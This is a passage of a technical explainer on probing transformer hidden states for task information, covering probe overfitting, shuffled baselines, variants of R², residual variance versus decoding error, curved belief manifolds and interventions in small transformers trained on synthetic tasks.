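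Adding prompts beyond the number of coordinates reduces the problem only gradually. For random labels, the average R² of a least-squares fit on the data it was fitted to is the number of coordinates divided by one less than the number of prompts. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.82 for 5,000 prompts and 0.08 for 50,000. Classifiers are even more flexible, because they only have to put each point on the correct side of a boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, half of the ways to assign two labels to 8,194 prompts allow perfect linear separation.

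The basic remedy for overfitting is to fit the map on some prompts and measure the error on others. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a linear classifier with 107,520 inputs reached an AUC of 1.000 on its training data, even though the labels had been shuffled. On test data with the real labels, its AUC was 0.492, about the same as guessing.

Overfitting can also hide information that is present. The main decoding experiment in *Before the Choice* (2026) had 2,625 training cases and 5,376 coordinates. In a follow-up, one score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A high error on new prompts may therefore mean only that the training set was too small. Plotting the error against the number of training prompts helps to check this.

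Regularization limits how freely the map can adapt, which lowers the number of prompts needed. Ridge regression does this by shrinking the weights. Another option is to discard directions in which the hidden states barely vary, since least squares can give them enormous weights. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, discard directions whose spread falls below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff by 10-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing a map on each part after fitting it to the other nine. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) combines both methods for belief states in pretrained models, keeping only the directions with the most spread and then applying ridge regression. Either method can miss a task that the model encodes in a direction with little spread.

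Checking whether a linear map captures how the hidden state depends on the weights requires held-out tasks, because a map can pass a test on new prompts from the same few tasks without capturing this. Suppose a study uses 20 regression tasks with 500 prompts each, and the hidden states of each task form a tight cluster. If the hidden state has at least 19 coordinates and the cluster centres are not specially aligned, a linear map can send the 20 centres to any 20 lists of numbers. A map could therefore fit equally well if each task were given another task's weights as its target, and it would still pass a test on new prompts from those 20 tasks.

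If the tasks are labels, a fit can't predict a label that was missing from its training data, but researchers can hold out whole types of context instead. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out types of scenario so that a classifier can't rely on events that recur within a type.

Shuffled labels provide a baseline for the whole procedure. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* describes the usual version, which permutes the targets among the training examples, refits the map with the same settings and tests it on unshuffled data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this for classifiers that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 in the best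 one. A study that reports its best layer should therefore compare it with the best layer under shuffling.

Shuffling targets among individual prompts would not reveal the problem with the 20 tasks, because it breaks up the clusters. Swapping targets between whole tasks keeps the clusters intact. Control tasks, covered later, use a similar idea.

A shuffled baseline also doesn't show how much of the fit is due to training. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' setups, the held-out R² for both belief states was at least 0.83 in a network with random weights, so an R² of 0.83 for this model would not be evidence of learning. Training raised it to at least 0.998. The shuffled fits had an R² near 0 throughout, which rules out overfitting as the cause of the 0.83. The sequences were only eight tokens long, and even random weights pass on some information about the tokens.

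### R² with several coordinates

When the target has several coordinates, "explained variance" can refer to different quantities. The joint R² is one minus the ratio of squared error to variance, with each summed over all coordinates. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues use this version, and the 0.9 for the reverse fit above is also a joint R². Another option is to average the R² values of the individual coordinates. In the same reverse fit, the label explains all of the variance in the first coordinate and none in the second, so the average is 0.5.

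A third version divides each prompt's squared error by that prompt's squared distance from the mean and averages these ratios. It gives extra weight to prompts near the mean, where a small error can produce a large ratio. The joint version instead gives the most weight to the coordinates with the widest spread, which in a reverse fit may be the rogue dimensions described earlier.

### Raw hidden states or averages

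Researchers can fit a map to the individual hidden states or to one average per task. Replacing the four points with their task means, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), raises the reverse R² from 0.9 to 1. With the extra coordinate of 30 or −30, averaging raises it from 0.01 to 1. Averaging removes the variation between prompts of the same task, which is what representation variation measures. R² on averages can therefore be high even when the hidden states depend mostly on the prompt's wording.

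Averaging over each task's prompts is still useful for studying how the task means are arranged, since differences between prompts of the same task are then noise that no function of the task could explain. Averaging also gives every task equal weight, however many prompts it has. But it reduces 10,000 prompts from 20 tasks to 20 data points, which makes overfitting much more likely in decoding fits.

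### The grid-walker study

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) applies both directions of fit to a problem in which the ideal encoding is known exactly. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and moves left, right, up or down at each step. It has to reach an endpoint after exactly 20 steps, and all valid paths to that endpoint are equally likely. The model sees the moves so far, within a window of eight moves, and predicts the next one. The study has three versions:

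- Walker L has to return to the origin.
- Walker D ends at (−4, 0) or (4, 0), with equal probability.
- Walker O has to return to the origin while avoiding obstacles at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0).

The order of past moves does not affect future moves. "Right, up, right" and "up, right, right" both lead to (2, 1) after three steps and have the same possible continuations. Position and time are therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. For Walker L, a simple formula gives the probabilities of the next move. At (2, 1) with 17 steps left, they are about 31% for left, 28% for down, 22% for up and 19% for right.

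The researchers represent the statistic by three numbers, x/t, y/t and log t, where (x, y) is the position and t is the number of steps taken. At (2, 1) after three steps, these are 0.67, 0.33 and 1.10. The researchers contrast this statistic with another set of three numbers, the effective field, which determines only the next move. Positions with the same effective field can have different values of the statistic. For example, Walker O can only move up or down from (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), with the same probabilities at all three squares, but its later options differ.

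All 36 of the trained transformers, which had one or two layers, came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss. A linear fit to the final layer recovers the effective field almost perfectly. This is nearly inevitable, because the model computes its prediction linearly from the final hidden state, and the effective field is a linear function of the log-probabilities. Position and time are linearly decodable just after the first attention step in all three versions, which is a more informative result.

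The researchers then reversed the fit and predicted the hidden state from the three numbers, using one average hidden state for each combination of position and time. The R² of this reverse fit was between 0.86 and 0.99 after attention. The hidden states have at least 32 coordinates, so a fit with only three inputs could not reach these values by overfitting. After attention, position and time account for most of the differences between the averages.

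An analysis of the attention head explains these numbers. The head gives roughly equal weight to all past moves and copies from each the sum of a direction vector and a time-step vector. The average of the direction vectors is a linear function of x/t and y/t, while the average of the time-step vectors depends only on t. Log t approximates this second average well but not perfectly, because a second component accounts for about 6% of the variation with time. Part of the reverse error may therefore come from the choice of log t rather than from anything else the model encodes. A code of x, y and t would contain the same information as one of x/t, y/t and log t, but the linear fit would be different because no linear map converts one code into the other.

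The reverse R² uses averaged hidden states, so it does not measure how much hidden states differ between paths that reach the same square. These paths can have different hidden states if their last moves differ, because the hidden state after attention still includes the vector for the current move.

A further test used 10-fold cross-validation and held out whole combinations of position and time. R² was about 0.85 to 0.99 just after attention and dropped after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the next step in the layer. The table gives the values for models with one layer and one attention head.

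| Version | After attention, 32 coordinates | After MLP, 32 coordinates | After attention, 128 coordinates | After MLP, 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker L | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.967 | 0.775 |
| Walker D | 0.969 | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.750 |
| Walker O | 0.907 | 0.402 | 0.842 | 0.078 |

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this fit. It mostly describes recovering the three numbers from the hidden state, but for held-out states its methods appendix describes predicting the hidden state from the three numbers. The direction matters because the fit uses only a few hundred averages, one for each combination of position and time, and the widest models have 256 coordinates. Recovering the three numbers from that many coordinates could overfit badly, whereas the reverse fit, with only three inputs, could not. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, since the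 drop also occurs in the models with 32 coordinates.

The researchers conclude that the MLP bends the shared grid into a shape specific to each version's next-move probabilities. A nonlinear step can preserve information while making it harder for a linear map to recover, so the drop alone does not mean that the model has discarded the position. The held-out test used random folds, so most held-out squares had neighbours in the training data, and the test provides little evidence about squares far from those used for the fit.

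For comparison, the study trained 60 recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its memory forward in a hidden state. Most of them came about as close to the lowest possible loss as the transformers did, and the worst was only 0.25% above it. At moderate widths, decoding fits recovered both the three numbers and the effective field almost perfectly, so decoding alone would not distinguish the two architectures. In the reverse fits, however, position and time explained only 48% to 79% of the variance of the recurrent networks' averaged hidden states. The effective field explained about 91% for Walker L, 43% for Walker D and 13% for Walker O. The recurrent networks encode the position mixed with other information that varies from state to state.

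## What does a low value mean, and when do the two measures disagree?

A low residual variance ratio means hidden states of the same task lie close together compared with the overall spread. A low decoding error means a linear map can recover the task from the hidden state, and either measure can be low when the other is not.

### Why a reverse fit to task labels gives the residual variance ratio

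If a reverse fit has one input for each task label, its error share equals the residual variance ratio, which was 0.1 for the four points. To prove this in general, let each input equal 1 for prompts of one task and 0 for all other prompts. The fit then predicts the same vector p(t) for every prompt of task t, and least squares can set each p(t) independently.

The step from p(t) to a hidden state h is the step from p(t) to the task mean m(t) plus the step from m(t) to h. As in the law of total variance, the cross term averages to zero, so for any p(t):

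average of ‖h − p(t)‖² = within-task variance of t + ‖m(t) − p(t)‖²

Only the last term depends on p(t), and it is smallest, at 0, when p(t) = m(t). The best prediction is therefore the task mean, and the remaining error is the average within-task variance. Dividing by the total variance gives:

1 − R² of the reverse fit = within-task variance ÷ total variance = residual variance ratio

The same proof works with one indicator for each combination of task and current token. It then gives Yan and colleagues' ratio if all combinations are equally common.

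Coding two tasks as +1 and −1 gives the same result as using indicators, because a straight line can pass through any two means. Numbering three tasks 1, 2 and 3 generally changes the result, because it forces the three predictions to be equally spaced along a line.

### When the task is a number

If the task is a number z, or a list of numbers such as regression weights, a linear reverse fit predicts p(z) = c + Bz, where c is a fixed vector and B a matrix of weights. The equation above still holds for each task. Averaging it over tasks gives:

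error of the reverse fit = average within-task variance + average of ‖m(z) − p(z)‖²

The last term, which statisticians call lack of fit, is the mean squared distance from the task means to the fitted line. Changing the line doesn't affect the within-task variance, so the error share cannot fall below the residual variance ratio. The two are equal only if the task means lie exactly on the line.

For example, take three tasks with z = −1, 0 and 1, and let the hidden state be (3z, 3z², 1) for one wording and (3z, 3z², −1) for another. The task means are (−3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0), which lie on a curve. The best linear prediction is (3z, 2, 0). It matches the first coordinate of each mean but misses the second by 1, 2 and 1, so the lack of fit is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The within-task variance is 1 and the total variance is 9. A reverse fit from indicators leaves an error of 1/9, or 0.11,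 while a reverse fit from z leaves 3/9, or 0.33. The difference of 0.22 is entirely due to the task means lying on a curve instead of a line.

Running both fits on the same data shows why a reverse fit from z has a large error. If the fit from indicators does much better, the task means depend nonlinearly on z. If it does no better, the error comes from hidden states varying between prompts of the same task. The comparison requires several prompts per task. When every prompt has its own regression weights, each task has only one hidden state, which makes the two sources of error impossible to separate.

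Averaging each data point over N prompts, as in the grid-walker study, leaves only about 1/N of the within-task variance, so the linear-fit error is mostly lack of fit.

### Three cases of disagreement

The error of a decoding fit need not equal the residual variance ratio, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the original four points, whose first coordinate encodes the task and whose second encodes the wording, and three cases in which at least one measure is misleading.

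| Hidden states | Target of the decoding fit | Within-task variance | Residual variance ratio | TDNV | Decoding error (1 − R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±3, ±1) | task | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (±3, ±10) | task | 100 | 0.92 | 5.6 | 0 |
| One vector for all prompts | task | 0 | undefined | undefined | 1 |
| (±1, ±1), one corner per task | product of the coordinates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Variation can be high even when the decoding error is zero. With the points (±3, ±10), wording accounts for 100 of the 109 units of total variance, but dividing the first coordinate by 3 still gives the task label.

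A formula from Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, explains the discrepancy. It gives the smallest possible error of a linear map from hidden states to K indicator variables when all K categories are equally common. Expressed as 1 − R², it becomes:

decoding error = 1 − T ÷ (K − 1)

In general, T is the trace of S_total⁻¹ S_means, where S_total is the covariance matrix of all the hidden states and S_means is the covariance matrix of the task means. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, T is the sum, over coordinates, of the variance of the task means divided by the total variance. Here that gives 9/9 + 0/100 = 1, so the error is 0. A high-variance coordinate without task information therefore has no effect on T. The residual variance ratio adds up the variances before dividing, which gives 1 − 9/109.

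Xu and Liu also proved that if the hidden state has more coordinates than there are categories, the spread within categories can grow without limit while the category means and the classifier's loss stay the same. The extra spread only has to lie in directions orthogonal to the classifier's weights. In an image classifier they trained on ImageNet, the within-category spread fell steadily along the directions that separate the category means and kept rising in all other directions. Total within-category variance can therefore increase while the categories become better separated.

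If every prompt of every task produces the same vector, the vectors carry no information about the task, yet within-task variance is 0, its best possible value. The decoding fit can only predict the average label, so its error is 1. The residual variance ratio and TDNV are both undefined (0 ÷ 0). In practice, hidden states are never exactly equal. If they differ only by a little noise unrelated to the task, the residual variance ratio is close to 1 and TDNV is very large, so both normalized measures show that task information is missing. Raw within-task variance doesn't show this, because it stays close to 0.

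Hidden states can separate tasks perfectly and still give a linear fit with an R² of 0. Suppose the hidden states for four tasks are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with no variation between prompts for the same task. The coordinates might encode the answers to two yes-or-no questions about the task. Their product is then 1 if the answers agree and −1 if they differ, so the hidden state determines it exactly. But at each value of either coordinate, the product is 1 at one point and −1 at the other. Both weights in a least-squares fit to the product are therefore 0, and so is R².

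Even when the targets are four indicators, one for each corner, the linear fit leaves an error. T is 2 and K − 1 is 3, so the decoding error is 1/3. For each corner, the fitted scores are 0.75 for the correct indicator, 0.25 for the two neighbouring corners and −0.25 for the opposite one. Choosing the highest score therefore always identifies the correct corner, although R² is only 0.67.

The problem arises because all four task means lie in one plane. If they formed a pyramid with a triangular base, a linear map could match any property of the four tasks, including the product. But if a model encodes two properties of a task by adding one vector for each, the four means lie in one plane however many coordinates the hidden state has.

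*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black discs from white ones, but probes for distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99% in the fourth layer. If we code each distinction as +1 or −1, a disc's colour is the product of its owner (current player or opponent) and the colour of the player to move. Someone who tested only black against white could have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear encoding of the board.

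The same survey lists models that encode days of the week on a circle. A linear map from seven evenly spaced points on a circle to the numbers 1 to 7 has an R² of 0.66, because day 7 is next to day 1. If the target is the day's horizontal and vertical position on the circle, R² is 1. A high linear-fit error may therefore mean only that the researcher chose an unsuitable numerical code for the task.

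### What happens when the hidden space is stretched

Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns the points (±3, ±1) into (±3, ±10). The residual variance ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.92, but the decoding error remains 0. The same holds for any invertible linear map, meaning one that another linear map can undo. Suppose each hidden state h becomes h′ = Ah + c, with A invertible. For any decoding weights w and constant b, set

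w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c

Then w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b for every prompt. The same predictions are possible before and after the change, so the smallest error is the same. This argument does not cover ridge regression, because w′ can be longer or shorter than w.

By contrast, the joint R² of a reverse fit and the residual variance ratio are guaranteed to stay the same only when the hidden states are shifted, rotated, reflected or scaled equally in all directions.

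Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that "linear representation" refers to several claims, which remain true under different changes of coordinates. A linear readout is still possible after any invertible linear map, but cosines and rankings of directions by explained variance depend on angles and relative lengths, which such a map can change. Researchers who find a direction with a probe and then interpret its cosine with another direction are therefore making a stronger claim than the probe alone supports.

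The choice matters because later weights can sometimes compensate for a stretch of the hidden states, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted invertible maps before the final layer of trained image classifiers and put the inverse map into that layer's weights, so the predictions stayed the same. In a small digit-recognition network, however, the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The old and new sets of an image's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.72 (the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either set). In a second network, trained on photographs, the average change in cosine was smaller, 0.05, but the overlap was almost the same.

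Transformers have less of this freedom because most current models rescale the hidden state according to its overall size before each attention or perceptron step. Stretching one coordinate changes this size by a different factor for each prompt, and fixed weights can't generally compensate. Attention heads allow more freedom. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, applying any invertible map to the query vectors leaves the output unchanged if the matching inverse map is applied to the key vectors. Lengths and angles among queries or among keys are therefore less meaningful than those among hidden states.

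Insensitivity to stretching also has drawbacks, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes for measures that compare two networks. Such a measure ignores the relative scale of directions, although scale affects how networks train. It also gives the same score to all representations with at least as many coordinates as data points. Decoding error has a similar weakness when researchers measure it on the data used for the fit.

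Xu and Liu nevertheless prefer a measure of variation that stretching does not change. Their variability collapse index is 1 − T ÷ r, where r is the number of independent directions in which the category means differ. If the K means have no special alignment, r is K − 1 and the index equals the decoding error for indicators. The index is 0 for both (±3, ±1) and (±3, ±10). It is also 0 for the four corners, where r is 2, whereas the decoding error is 1/3 because the corners lie in a plane.

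### Three meanings of context independence

Researchers may call a task representation context-independent on the strength of any of three claims:

- The task and the current token together determine the hidden state.
- The contributions of task and token add up, so a task shifts the hidden state by the same vector whatever the token.
- The same direction carries the task in every context.

If each group is a combination of task and token, the residual variance ratio tests whether task and token together determine the hidden state. The interaction share tests whether their contributions are additive. Testing for a shared direction requires fitting it in one context and testing it in another, which a later section covers.

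The examples below distinguish the claims, using wording instead of the current token. Each vector is the hidden state shared by many prompts, so task and wording determine the hidden state in every row.

| Task A, two wordings | Task B, two wordings | Interaction share | Task A minus task B, for each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1) | (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | 0 | (6, 0), (6, 0) |
| (3, 1), (1, −1) | (−3, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.17 | (6, 0), (2, 0) |
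| (3, 1), (−3, −1) | (−3, 1), (3, −1) | 0.90 | (6, 0), (−6, 0) |

In the middle row, the task moves the hidden state in the same direction for both wordings but by different amounts. The contributions do not add, but the sign of the first coordinate always identifies the task. In the bottom row, the task moves the hidden state in opposite directions for the two wordings, so a probe fitted to one wording would be right every time on that wording and wrong every time on the other. A linear fit to both wordings together has an R² of 0 because the label is proportional to the product of the coordinates.

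If task and token contributions add exactly, the difference between two tasks is the same vector in every context, so the direction is shared as well. The interaction share compares only the averages for each combination of task and token, so it can be 0 even when most of the variation lies within the combinations. Showing that the contributions add in individual hidden states therefore requires a low residual variance ratio as well as a low interaction share.

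The two scores can differ widely in trained models. In an artificial Markov chain problem from Yan and colleagues, each task is a table of next-token probabilities for each current token. At the end of the context, the last layer has a residual variance ratio of 0.005 but an interaction share of 0.512. Task and token almost completely determine the hidden state, but about half of the variation between task-token combinations is interaction. In Yan and colleagues' dice problem, where each token is an independent roll of a biased die, both scores are 0.004 in the last layer.

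The difference probably reflects what the last layer has to produce. The ideal prediction depends only on the task in the dice problem, but in the Markov problem it also depends on the current token, which selects a row of the task's table. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the model's output scores to a regression that already contained task and token. The scores accounted for essentially all of the interaction between task and token in the late layers.

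Low values of both measures may reflect the current token rather than the task, as in the early layers of the Markov model. In the first layer, the residual variance ratio is 0.037 and the interaction share is below 0.001. But in the first two layers, the task explains only about 3% to 5% of the variation that the token and the output scores do not explain.

Each transformer layer adds its outputs to the hidden state, but this does not guarantee that task and token contributions add either. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a hidden state is a linear function of the outputs of earlier attention and perceptron steps, but those outputs are nonlinear functions of earlier hidden states. Each output can therefore depend on task and token jointly. For the same reason, adding a vector at one layer does not simply add that vector, or a fixed linear transformation of it, to later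 layers.

The note assumes useful linearity only at the end of the network, where the prediction scores are a linear function of the last layer's output. According to Lee and colleagues, two influential theoretical arguments for linear representations also apply only to the final layer. A low linear-fit error in a middle layer is therefore an empirical finding about that model and task.

### Curved belief manifolds

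In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a small, open pretrained model whose task means lie on a curve. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The task is the distribution's mean and standard deviation, which the prompt never states. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution.

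The researchers saved hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states traced a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve. The researchers call these curves belief manifolds because each corresponds to the distribution the model inferred from the prompt. Models from two other families, LFM and OLMo, had similar curves.

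A linear classifier with a separate direction for each of nine means was 87% accurate on held-out data in the first layer and 99% in the last. But when the researchers trained a classifier only to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 and applied it to pairs of neighbouring means further along the curve, its accuracy fell with distance. The directions of the nine-way classifier also changed gradually from one mean to the next. The researchers call such a family of directions, each suited to one part of the curve, a linear field probe.

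The three-task example with means (−3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0) shows how a curve limits transfer. The step from z = −1 to z = 0 is (3, −3, 0), and the step from z = 0 to z = 1 is (3, 3, 0). These steps are at right angles, so a classifier that scores hidden states along the step from z = −1 to z = 0 gives the tasks z = 0 and z = 1 the same score, even though the first coordinate decodes all three tasks without error.

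Poor transfer between local classifiers therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that works along the whole curve. Sarfati and colleagues likewise note that classes on a curved surface can be linearly separable. But a linear fit in the reverse direction, from the mean to the hidden state, always shows lack of fit on a curve, because no straight line can follow it. A researcher who saw only the error of that fit could mistake the curve for variation between prompts, even if the hidden states changed smoothly and predictably with the mean.

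The bend also affected what the model predicted. When the researchers moved last-layer hidden states in a straight line from the average state for a mean of 300 towards the average state for a mean of 700, the predicted mean passed through 500, but the predicted spread became much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. In the three-task example, the midpoint between the means for z = −1 and z = 1 is (0, 3, 0), but the mean for z = 0 is (0, 0, 0).

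The effects of the mean and the standard deviation on the average hidden state were not additive either. The researchers fitted one curve for each parameter, both passing through the point for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. They then predicted the average hidden states for other combinations by adding the shifts along the two curves. The predictions did not match the actual averages, possibly because the two parameters interact.

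## What do the measures show in small transformers trained on known tasks?

Researchers who generate the training data themselves know all the tasks the model was trained on and exactly how certain of the task it should be after ten examples. Nobody knows this for a pretrained model. If a residual variance ratio is high or a linear fit is poor, researchers with this information can check whether the model failed to learn the task or the measure was unsuitable.

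### Four artificial problems

Yan and colleagues trained transformers on four kinds of sequence. A hidden task generates each sequence.

- **Biased dice:** The task is a list of six probabilities, one per face, and each token is an independent roll.
- **Linear regression:** The task is a list of six weights, and the tokens alternate between inputs and noisy outputs.
- **Markov chains:** The task is a table with six rows, and the row for the current token gives the probabilities of the next one.
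- **Planted brackets:** The task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, which appear in order at random places among unrelated tokens.

The regression model had 16 layers and the others had six. All had two attention heads per layer and hidden states with 128 coordinates. Training took 10 to 50 minutes on a single graphics card. For the first three problems, the main measurements come from models trained on three tasks.

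The ideal prediction follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the three dice show a six with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each die is equally likely to be the one rolled. After one six, Bayes' rule multiplies each die's prior probability by its chance of a six and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives posterior probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The ideal forecast for another six is the average of the three dice's chances, weighted by these posteriors, or 0.1/6 + 0.2/3 + 0.3/2 ≈ 0.23.

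Yan and colleagues tested four properties of the hidden states at a given layer:

1. **Stability:** In a long context, the task and the current token determine the hidden state, so the residual variance ratio approaches 0.
2. **Additivity:** In a long context, the hidden state is the sum of the average for its position, a task vector and a token vector.
3. **Interpolation:** In a shorter context, a weighted average of the task vectors replaces the single task vector. The weights are never negative and sum to one.
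4. **Posterior match:** These weights equal the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

In the dice example, a posterior match means that after one roll of six, the hidden state contains 1/6 of the first task vector, 1/3 of the second and 1/2 of the third. A posterior match implies interpolation. Once the posterior has settled on one task, a posterior match also implies additivity, which implies stability. A low residual variance ratio is therefore evidence for only the weakest of these properties.

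The researchers also proved that hidden states with all four properties contain enough for near-ideal prediction. Their construction adds a perceptron with one unit for each pair of task and token. The unit for task i and token j computes

max(0, weight of task i + [1 if the current token is j, otherwise 0] − 1)

The unit for task i and token j outputs the weight of task i if the current token is j. Otherwise it outputs 0, because a weight can't exceed 1. Each unit's output multiplies the next-token probabilities for its task and token, and the sum of these products is the ideal prediction. Three tasks and six tokens require 18 units. A second perceptron approximates the logarithm of the predicted probabilities, because the model's output step exponentiates its scores.

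The proof leaves out the normalization steps of real transformers and assumes that no task or token vector is a combination of the others. It shows that a transformer could predict this way, but not that training would produce such a transformer.

### Residuals and interactions at the end of the context

The table gives the two variance scores at the last position for dice and Markov chains.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
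|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, residual variance ratio | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Markov, residual variance ratio | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Dice, interaction share | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov, interaction share | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

In the six regression layers that Yan and colleagues report, the residual variance ratio is between 0.040 and 0.084. The interaction share rises with depth from below 0.001 to 0.117.

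The residual variance ratio is higher near the start of a sequence. Sequences from the same die begin with different rolls, and even an ideal predictor would assign different probabilities after them, so the higher ratio need not reflect an error in the model.

The task also isn't clearest in the layer with the lowest residual variance ratio. In the Markov model, Yan and colleagues accounted for the current token and the model's output scores, then measured how much of the remaining variation the task could explain. This share peaks at about 70% in the third and fourth layers and falls to 42% in the last. Over the same layers, the share that only the output scores explain rises to 86%. The middle layers are better for extracting task vectors than the last layer, even though the last layer has the lowest ratio.

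### Fitting hidden states as mixtures of tasks

To test interpolation, the researchers found the weights for each hidden state. The three task vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes this ambiguity.

Least squares first finds the best weights that sum to one, some of which may be negative. A second step subtracts the same amount from each weight and replaces negative results with zero. The amount is the one that keeps the sum at one. For example, (1.1, 0.2, −0.3) becomes (0.95, 0.05, 0).

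The interpolation formula fits well in most layers and positions, with an R² close to 1. In the last two layers of the Markov model, R² levels off at 0.60 and 0.52. The formula gives each token the same vector in every task, so it can't reproduce the large interaction in those layers.

An R² of 0.60 is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the fourth layer of the Markov model, the formula has an R² of 0.90 with the real task vectors and 0.58 with random vectors of the same length. Both versions include the position average and the token vector, which explain much of the variation without any task information.

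The weights are a better test. In the same layer, a linear fit from the weights to the true posterior has an R² of 0.98 on new data, compared with 0.16 for weights based on random vectors. Removing negative weights in the second step did not create this match, since it also holds without that step.

In the last layer of the Markov model, the weights track the posterior even more closely than in the middle layers, but the interpolation R² is only 0.52. The model's belief about the task is easy to read from the hidden state but accounts for less of that state than in the middle layers, which the reverse fit alone would not show.

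The task vectors don't depend on the researchers' task labels either. Yan and colleagues removed the average effect of the current token, found the directions of greatest spread and grouped the hidden states into three clusters. The cluster centres gave the same results as the labelled averages. Without the token correction, the interpolation R² fell from 0.90 to 0.81. In a model trained on 64 additional tasks, the task with the largest weight was the most probable one at only 51% of positions without the correction, compared with 99% with it. Token effects in this layer are about as large as task effects, so uncorrected directions of greatest spread mix the two.

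### Changing the mixture

Later layers might not use the weights, even if the weights match the posterior. To test this, the researchers chose new weights at random and used them to replace the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the task vectors. They left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, ran the remaining layers and compared the output with the ideal prediction for the new weights.

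For dice and Markov chains, KL divergence measures the distance from the target. It is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. With the edit, the divergence was 0.03 for dice, compared with 0.11 without it, and 0.06 for Markov chains, compared with 0.23. For regression, the root mean squared error relative to the target was 1.1 with the edit and 2.8 without it.

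Yan and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations in the Markov model. The first was that the model picks the most likely task instead of mixing tasks. When they edited the hidden state towards the most likely task alone, the divergence from the target mixture was 0.092, compared with 0.062 when they edited it towards the mixture itself. The second was that any change within the plane would have a similar effect. The divergence was 0.143 when they swapped two of the task vectors, which leaves the plane the same, and 0.198 when they relabelled all three. The position within the plane therefore matters, and each corner represents a particular task.

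### New tasks outside the task-vector plane

A model that only mixes its training tasks can't predict every new task. If none of three training dice shows a six more than 30% of the time, no mixture of them will either. Suppose a new die shows 72 sixes in 120 rolls. If every set of six probabilities is equally likely in advance, the ideal forecast for another six is (72 + 1) ÷ (120 + 6) = 0.58. This forecast requires only the counts in the context. The corresponding method is to count which token follows which for Markov chains, and to use ridge regression on the pairs in the prompt for regression tasks.

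To see when models switch from mixing to counting, the researchers trained them on three frequent tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks, which shared the other 10%. The models' predictions were closer to a mixture of training tasks when there were few rare tasks, but closer to the ideal prediction for an unknown task when there were many and the models had enough training. In the second case, the models also predicted newly drawn tasks better.

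Adding rare tasks causes the switch indirectly, by leaving less data for each of the others. In the Markov problem, the switch came at about 150 rare tasks. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data constant, the model was still mixing training tasks with 256 rare tasks. Increasing the model's width from 32 to 512 coordinates moved the switch from about 32 rare tasks to about 390, but did not remove it.

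As the number of rare tasks grew, the average hidden states for new tasks moved out of the plane defined by the three frequent tasks' vectors. With 1,024 rare tasks, this plane explained almost none of their variation. That alone is weak evidence for a separate encoding, since a random direction in 128 dimensions has on average only 2/128, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given plane.

The researchers therefore suppressed each part of the hidden state. One edit targeted the plane of the frequent tasks, and the other targeted a few directions perpendicular to it, found by optimization on the rare tasks. The table shows what percentage of the benefit of context the model lost, averaged over middle layers. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100% the predictions are worse than without it.

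| Problem | Plane suppressed: frequent tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: frequent tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 3%. For the optimized directions, the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, so removing only the component might do less damage. The separation also disappears in the last layers, where every task's prediction passes through the same output step.

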